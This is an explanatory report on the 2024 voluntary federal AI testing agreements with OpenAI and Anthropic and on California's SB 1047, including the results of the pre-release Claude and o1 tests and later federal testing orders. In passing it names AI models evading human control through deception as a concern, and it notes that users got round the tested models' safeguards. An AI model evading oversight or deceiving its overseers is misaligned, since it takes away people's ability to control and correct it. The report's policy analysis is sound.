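# Voluntary federal testing agreements and the mandatory safety duties of California's SB 1047

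## The two approaches of August 2024

American governments have tried both voluntary agreements and mandatory rules to manage the risks of the most capable AI models before release. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal testing body, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, on access to their new models for testing. On the same day, California's legislature finished passing Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large models and allowed a public official to take them to court if they fell short. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

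The two arrangements therefore never operated together. The agreements led to actual tests, while SB 1047 never became law. The bill's text shows what it would have required of companies, but not how California's Attorney General, auditors or courts would have applied those duties. State laws enacted since then have provided some experience with applying such duties, though on different terms.

### Frontier models and the case for testing first

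A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. The term has no single legal definition, and each law or agreement sets its own.

Because these models are general-purpose, their developers do not know in advance everything that users will be able to do with them. A model that helps a chemistry student may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, named three abilities of particular concern: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control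 through deception. The order made it federal policy to test for and reduce such risks before an AI system goes into use. California's legislators later gave much the same reasons for SB 1047, citing weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber capabilities.

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model's abilities or safeguards before public release. Its main appeal is that a developer that learns of a dangerous ability at that stage can still add safeguards or delay the launch. The developer has fewer options after release, especially if it has published the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, whatever the developer later decides.

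### From the White House commitments to the veto

The federal effort began in July 2023, when several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to put their most powerful new models through internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The document described safety evaluation as an open area of inquiry in which more work remained.

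The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. On this account, voluntary testing was a stopgap until there was law, rather than an alternative to it.

Executive Order 14110 added a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty was to apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The duty did not oblige companies to give the government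 their models to test, or to hold back a release because of their own test results.

On 1 November 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States would create an AI safety institute to evaluate the known and emerging risks of frontier models, Reuters reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so the institute could invite companies to cooperate but had no power to demand their models.

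State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. He said that the bill drew heavily on Biden's order, and he gave the lack of a federal AI safety statute as a reason for the state to act. The Senate passed a first version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Wiener amended the bill substantially in August, partly in response to industry advice, and the Senate had to vote again on the amended version.

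The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have imposed duties on developers from before training until well after release. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic damage. It would also have had to send the Attorney General signed statements of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly approved this version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 on 29 August.

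The federal agreements became public the same day. Each was a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement on how two parties will cooperate, usually without legal force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each MOU as a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. It linked the planned evaluations to Biden's order and the 2023 commitments, and did not mention California. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) discussed the agreements alongside the growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, citing the California bill as its example.

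For the next 31 days, the agreements were in place while the bill awaited the governor's decision. On 29 September, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) returned the bill to the Senate unsigned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom's main objection was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature did not override the veto. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, some of its duties would have started late, with the first audits not due until 2026.

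On the federal side, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, but the testing body survived under new names. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". After that order, the body took its current name, in use since autumn 2026, which appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Voluntary agreements with developers remain among its listed tasks.

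Three states have since enacted ideas from SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

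### Which models each approach reached

SB 1047 would have applied to a "covered model", and until 2027 a model could meet that definition in two ways. The main way was through initial training that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, though real training runs are slower.

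The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, so falling computing prices could have exempted larger models. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price of computing then halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without exceeding $100 million, and its model stays exempt despite exceeding the computing threshold. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to reset the computing threshold by regulation. The bill gave it no such power over the cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. The agency could have raised or lowered the computing threshold, but a powerful model that cost less than the dollar threshold to train would still have been exempt.

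Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, could also produce a covered model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer under the bill. Plain copies and some lesser modifications counted instead as "covered model derivatives". Several of the original developer's duties extended to these derivatives, so they continued to apply after a model left the company that trained it.

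Size determined who came under the law. What the law was meant to prevent was a separate matter, which the bill called "critical harm". The definition has four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
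- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's first three categories of harm follow the dangerous abilities in Biden's order fairly closely, but they cover the results of those abilities rather than the abilities themselves. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and people could disagree about which harms were comparable under the fourth category.

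The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a public textbook. It also excluded harm from a larger piece of software to which the model made no material contribution. The developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm.

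The federal agreements defined their scope in less detail. NIST's announcement referred to "major new models" without giving a computing threshold, cost or list of harms. The 2023 commitments had been somewhat more precise, since they covered models more powerful overall than any then released. That standard rises as stronger models are released. A model that only matched the best one on the market would fall outside it, whereas SB 1047 covered every model over its thresholds, even if equally strong ones were already on the market.

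The two approaches would therefore have reached overlapping but different sets of models. A new flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic that exceeded both of the bill's thresholds would have come under the agreement and the bill. A comparable model from Google or Meta would have come under only the bill, because the August announcement covered just OpenAI and Anthropic, while the bill applied to any private developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. In 2024, a model was more likely to come under only the agreement, since the bill's thresholds were set for models larger than any publicly known. A new OpenAI model could be important enough for federal testers to want early access but be trained with too little computing power for SB 1047 to apply.

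The looser federal wording allowed testers and companies to agree to examine a fairly small model that showed a surprising new skill, without waiting for a legislature or an agency to change a threshold. But it offered little help if they disagreed, because a developer could say it considered a release minor, and the announcement contained no criterion for checking that claim.

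## How the federal agreements worked

Under the 2024 agreements, the US AISI worked with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The two institutes published long technical reports on two of these tests. But NIST declined to share the text of the agreements, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*.

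### What the two sides agreed

According to NIST's announcement, the companies would give the US AISI access to their models and work with it to research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The US AISI also planned to work closely with the UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not require the companies to act on this feedback or to wait for it before launching a model.

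Because NIST withheld the texts of the agreements, the public does not know how far ahead of a launch a company had to hand over a model, how long the testers kept their access, or how close to the final product the tested version had to be. It is also unknown who decided what to publish, and whether the companies had promised to do anything specific if the testers found a dangerous ability. The published reports show what happened on two occasions, but not what the companies had agreed to do every time.

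NIST could perhaps have released the memorandums with sensitive details removed, such as an unreleased model's design and launch date. A minimum testing period or a rule on publishing results would be less obviously sensitive. The Congressional Research Service later observed that the agreements provided no public transparency about testing.

In a post on X, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at a national level". He did not name SB 1047 in the post, which Nextgov/FCW quoted.

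### From early access to a published report

The first published test was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI report that they received a version of the model for a limited period before its public release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings as they worked.

In many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent, connecting it to software tools and letting it take a series of steps towards a goal. At each step, the testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model returned a command. The software ran that command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and began the next step, until the model reached the goal or ran out of time. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter for running short programs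 and, for cybersecurity tasks, a program that turns compiled software back into more readable code.

With a set-up like this, a model can fail because it lacks the skill or because the software misreads its commands. Staff therefore first ran early versions of the evaluations on a "development set" of practice tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and virtual environments to fix the faults they found. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI used practice tasks distinct from the ones it later scored, so it could repair the software without tuning it to the scored tasks.

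Staff then ran the full set of evaluations and reviewed the results, correcting a few bugs they had missed. In the second published test, of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that problems remained after the first full run, so they returned to the practice tasks, reduced the errors and ran the whole set again.

In both cases the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before the model's release and published a report afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the report followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. The developers therefore had findings in time to act on them, but customers and outside researchers had no official results to consult on launch day. It is unclear whether either company made changes because of the tests. The summaries in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation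 of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mention none.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested Claude in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared it with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o to help judge what the new model would add to the tools people could already use.

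In biology, the US AISI tested Claude on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also answered. It used five of the eight categories, which contained 1,166 questions. Claude scored well below the experts on molecular cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well as they did on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. The US AISI gave Claude software tools for the sequence questions because the experts had tools too, and this raised its score significantly. Without the tools, the test would have understated what an ordinary user could do with the model. The UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.

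Both institutes measured cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a target system to find a hidden string of text. The US AISI used Cybench, a collection of 40 such challenges from public competitions. The UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts wrote privately. The advantage of private challenges is that they and their solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

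Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of the British tasks by the expertise needed to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. Claude solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks, compared with 82% and 29% for the best comparison model. On Cybench it solved 32.5% of the tasks, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%. UK AISI also had people work with the model on some tasks it had failed alone, to find out how little help it needed to succeed.

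These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure known as Pass@10. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds one time in ten would have about a 65% chance of solving the task. Pass@10 suits tasks where a user can easily see whether an attempt has worked, because an attacker who can try ten times with little effort does not need a reliable tool.

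In software and AI development, the US AISI asked models to improve the speed or quality of other machine-learning models. Scores ran from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%. On the UK AISI's private tasks, Claude had almost no lead in software engineering and a larger one in general reasoning. In the fourth domain, both institutes found that users could often get round the safeguards in the version they tested, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

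### The test of o1

The o1 test covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The testers compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o, the upgraded Claude and the earlier version of Claude. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the US AISI with cybersecurity, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Access to such specialists is one advantage government testers have over most private ones.

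On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the 40 tasks within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the next best model. This was the clearest advance in either report. The standard errors are large, about eight percentage points for each score, so the gap could partly reflect the choice of tasks. The results for individual tasks are more persuasive, because the 18 tasks o1 solved included every task that any of the other four models solved and three cryptography problems that none of them solved.

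In the same tests, none of the five models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. But the institute stopped each attempt after 100 messages, and o1 was still solving additional tasks late in its attempts, when the other models had mostly levelled off. Some of o1's failures may therefore have come from the message limit.

o1's results on UK AISI's 47 tasks were less striking. It solved 79% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks, and the upgraded Claude did better on both. (An overview line in the report gives the apprentice score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.) In biology, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and tools again improved its results, particularly on DNA and protein sequences.

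The table gives the main percentages from the two tests. The tests used different comparison models, and the institutes warned that small gaps may fall within the margin of error.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber tasks, UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks, UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
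| Improving machine-learning models, US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice row shows how easily these scores can change. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in its own test and 46% as a comparison model in the o1 test a few weeks later. The first test had 14 tasks at that level and the second had 13, so one more success raises the score by more than seven percentage points.

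The institutes also tested a version of o1 that differed from the one OpenAI sold. It lacked the full set of mitigations, or protective measures, that OpenAI planned for the public release. This can be appropriate for a test of abilities, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse can hide what it is able to do. But the results do not show how the finished product would have responded to a malicious user, and they could make it look more dangerous than it was. The tested version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to compensate, but US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

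### What the results could not settle

Both reports include a disclaimer near the start that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes described their findings as preliminary and a partial assessment of abilities at one point in time. They also warned against using the comparisons to choose between products.

A government body has reason to avoid seeming to endorse a company's product, but the disclaimer was also justified because the tests measured only what a model could do under set conditions. The harm that results from an ability also depends on factors such as who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, whether attackers already have something equally good, and how well their targets can defend themselves. The institutes said that assessing the size and probability of the risks would require considering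 factors outside their evaluation. So a company could not fairly have cited a test as official approval, and a high score was not a finding that release would be wrong.

Low scores were not strong evidence of safety either. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover, in the months after release, techniques that the testers had no time to try. Both institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got further. In its tests of o1's hacking skills, UK AISI tried only one kind of agent software and did not adapt it to individual tasks. It concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

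The tests were also limited in what they covered. UK AISI's scale of cyber skill runs up to the level of a well-resourced nation state, but most of its tasks tested the two lowest levels above zero. Only two tasks reached expert level, and none went higher. UK AISI also did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical national infrastructure. In biology, the US AISI tested ordinary research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. The published results are therefore only indirect evidence about the critical harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

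Most of these shortcomings result from the short period of access. To address them, the institutes proposed longer tests, more resources, more varied agent software and observation of models in actual use. They also planned more extensive tests after release.

The exercise gave the government practice, its own measurements and a working relationship with two developers, and it gave the developers an outside view of their models before launch. But under the disclaimer, each developer still made its own decision on release.

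### New terms and new companies

After President Trump took office in January 2025, the testing body continued to test models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Observers had expected the body to shift its focus from AI safety to faster AI development.

By the spring of 2026 the White House was taking more interest in testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes two meetings the Office of the National Cyber Director held with industry about security concerns raised by advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems that federal, state and local governments deploy.

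On 5 May 2026, the body, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with the two original partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". The new agreements raised the number of companies with announced agreements from two to five and closed much of the 2024 gap in coverage, though Meta was still not among them.

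NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not compare the old and new terms, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what changed, but it does show a stronger emphasis on national security. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. CAISI convenes these experts in the TRAINS Taskforce, which regularly provides feedback.

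According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is far more than the two joint tests of 2024, and it shows that companies continued to provide access under two administrations. NIST did not list the models or the findings, so the total does not show how thorough or useful the testing was.

By then, developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, as in the o1 test, so that evaluators could examine national security risks thoroughly. Such tests are a useful guide to the worst case because a user who broke through a released model's safeguards might reach abilities close to those the evaluators saw. The practice also makes the government's own security more important, since a leaked model without safeguards could cause the kind of harm the evaluators are looking for.

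### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a further testing arrangement. Its third section covers new frontier models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). They must consult NIST, which had run the federal tests until then, and other bodies.

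The order directed these agencies to build a classified set of tests for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and to choose a threshold for it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model reaches the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The phrase resembles SB 1047's "covered model", but that term depended on computing power and cost, whereas the order's term depends on what the finished or partly finished model can do. An ability threshold can catch a small but dangerous model, but because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model has reached it.

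Under the order, developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days from the developer's planned release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that news reports have often cited. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company that offers three days of access could still be taking part. This matters because lack of time was one of the main weaknesses the testers reported in 2024.

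Trump's order also states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. It places no duty on companies comparable to the one in Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. The Congressional Research Service's analysis of Trump's order pointed to gaps that could result if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to reveal the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats makes the government a more attractive target.

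The new threshold depends only on cyber abilities, whereas the 2024 joint tests also covered biology and AI development. A model that offered unusual help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition. CAISI could presumably still test such a model under its own agreements, which have no such restriction.

A review shortly before release may also come too late for some dangers. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) called for new technical practices and controls in response, though the institute said it did not seek to impose requirements on developers.

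Without licensing, the government still had other powers. In June 2026 it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Companies deciding whether to volunteer a model know that the government has used compulsion before.

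### A testing framework that remains secret

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read.

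It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because developers who knew the test questions could train their models on them, and a detailed test of hacking skills might help attackers. These reasons apply much less to the procedural rules, which cover matters such as how the government protects a company's intellectual property, who may see a model, and how officials pick trusted partners.

Even so, the White House decided to show the framework only to companies in the process. It held staff-level meetings with industry on 4 August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected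 to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Secrecy can also favour large companies, because developers that have read the rules can plan their training, security and release dates around them while their rivals must guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. These developers have particular reason to want the details in advance because they cannot recall a model after release.

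In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the account is right, the pause removed the part of the 2024 arrangement that had let outsiders judge the quality of the tests.

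CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 29 September, the White House published a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments on safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

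The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November the administration had declined in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. More than two years after NIST withheld the first memorandums, only the government and the companies it had chosen to inform knew the rules for federal testing.

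## Safety protocols and the decision to release

Like the federal agreements, SB 1047 would have left the decision to release a model to its developer. But it would also have regulated how the developer made that decision and banned the use or release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 22603 lists these duties roughly in the order a company would encounter them while building a model.

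### Before training

Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a developer first had to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers who break into an organisation's network and stay there. Starting early makes sense because a thief can copy a model's weights before launch, and testing at release cannot undo the theft.

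The developer also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and all covered model derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid whose operator relied on the model. The bill left each developer to describe in its own protocol the conditions that would require a shutdown.

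The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an earlier draft would force developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and make it harder to release them openly. In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of that draft, proposed a simpler definition of the shutdown capability. A developer could build it into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and it did not have to cover derivatives outside the developer's control. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to be able to shut down only its own copies. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that this treated open models more leniently than closed ones, even though open models can be unsafe partly because they cannot be recalled. The bill required developers to address that danger before publishing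 the weights.

The longest of the pre-training duties concerned the safety and security protocol, the written plan for managing the model's risks. It had to describe:

- protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the developer implemented them successfully;
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the conditions for a full shutdown;
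- the way the developer could change the protocol.

The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to test thoroughly before launch would probably have been too vague, but a developer could have met this standard by promising that a particular team would run listed tests and that a named executive would stop the release above a stated score. The bill did not specify the tests or the score. Its supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stresses that developers were free to decide how to prevent critical harms, and that the bill prescribed no particular way to achieve adequate cybersecurity.

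The testing procedure had to assess the model both as it left training and after "post-training modifications", which include fine-tuning, removing safeguards, and connecting the model to tools or other software. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to help create another dangerous one.

The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of its model against such changes. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) for GPT-4's training data. It compared this with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, can start to change a model's behaviour. On these figures, fine-tuning can alter a model with about one 65-millionth of its original training data. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until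 someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that first made a model subject to the bill.

The final definition of a derivative may not have covered cheap changes of this kind. The only fine-tuned copies it expressly lists are those fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars. thezvi nonetheless read the bill as making the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, and a court might have agreed. The duty to assess post-training modifications would have applied either way, because it covers fine-tuning of any size.

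SB 1047 would have required a developer to follow its safety protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. The developer could have redacted passages only where this was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version. NIST withheld the whole text of the federal memorandums for commercial reasons, whereas a California developer would have had to justify each redaction.

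When a developer writes its safety plan before training, nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An earlier draft of the bill made this problem worse by letting a developer avoid most of the duties if it determined, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The committee removed the exemption. The final bill required a developer to set its testing procedure before training and carry out the assessment afterwards.

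### Before use or release

The next duties applied before the developer made the model available to the public or to customers, or used it for any purpose beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. For example, a company would have had to meet them before its engineers used an unreleased model to help write its commercial software. The exception for evaluation mattered because a developer has to run a model to find out how dangerous it is.

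At this point the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests and results, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep these records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The bill did not require publication, so the developer could keep its test questions out of other models' training data while preserving the evidence for an investigation.

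The developer then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to the model. Detailed logs might largely achieve this for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Tracing a model's actions is much harder when its weights are published and strangers run it on their own computers, which is presumably why the duty had so many qualifications.

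Developers would have had to assess what a model could do, but the bill would have banned its release only if the risk was unreasonable, which depended partly on how the model was released. Suppose a new model could give a non-expert real help with making a pathogen. The developer would have had to record that finding, but it could still have offered the model through its own website if filters and monitoring reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Publishing the model's weights might have been illegal, because users could remove the filters and the developer could not monitor them.

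A developer's duties continued after launch. Every year it had to re-evaluate the procedures, protections, safeguards and capabilities it had put in place under the section.

### Reasonable care and the release ban

Reasonable care is the standard courts use to decide whether someone was negligent, and it means the caution an ordinarily prudent person would use in the same circumstances. In a legal guide's example quoted by thezvi, a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off will probably have to pay for any resulting injuries. The standard lets a developer weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and it does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

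Earlier drafts required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Legislators replaced this with reasonable care in August 2024, in amendments that often followed suggestions from Anthropic. thezvi considered the new standard more relaxed. It shifted the focus from the result the developer promised to the developer's conduct, which helps a developer that works carefully but cannot fully predict how a new model will behave.

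Section 22606(b) gave four factors for judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- how the protocol, both on paper and in practice, measured up to the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models;
- how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

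The bill described these factors as "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could still have faced legal action after following a poor protocol exactly, and one lapse from a good protocol would not automatically have proved carelessness.

The comparison with other developers could have raised standards over time. If one company began testing for a new danger and described the tests in its published protocol, a rival that ignored the danger would have found it harder to claim reasonable care. But the comparison could also have protected developers with weak protocols, which look acceptable when all the others are weak. A court could still have found such a developer careless, though it would have had less to compare the developer's protocol with.

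Under the draft of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that this arguably required developers only to try their best not to release the model. It replaced the wording with a clear prohibition, which it defended as a measure for extreme cases. It also pointed out that the bill created no licensing regime, so developers did not need the state's permission to release a model.

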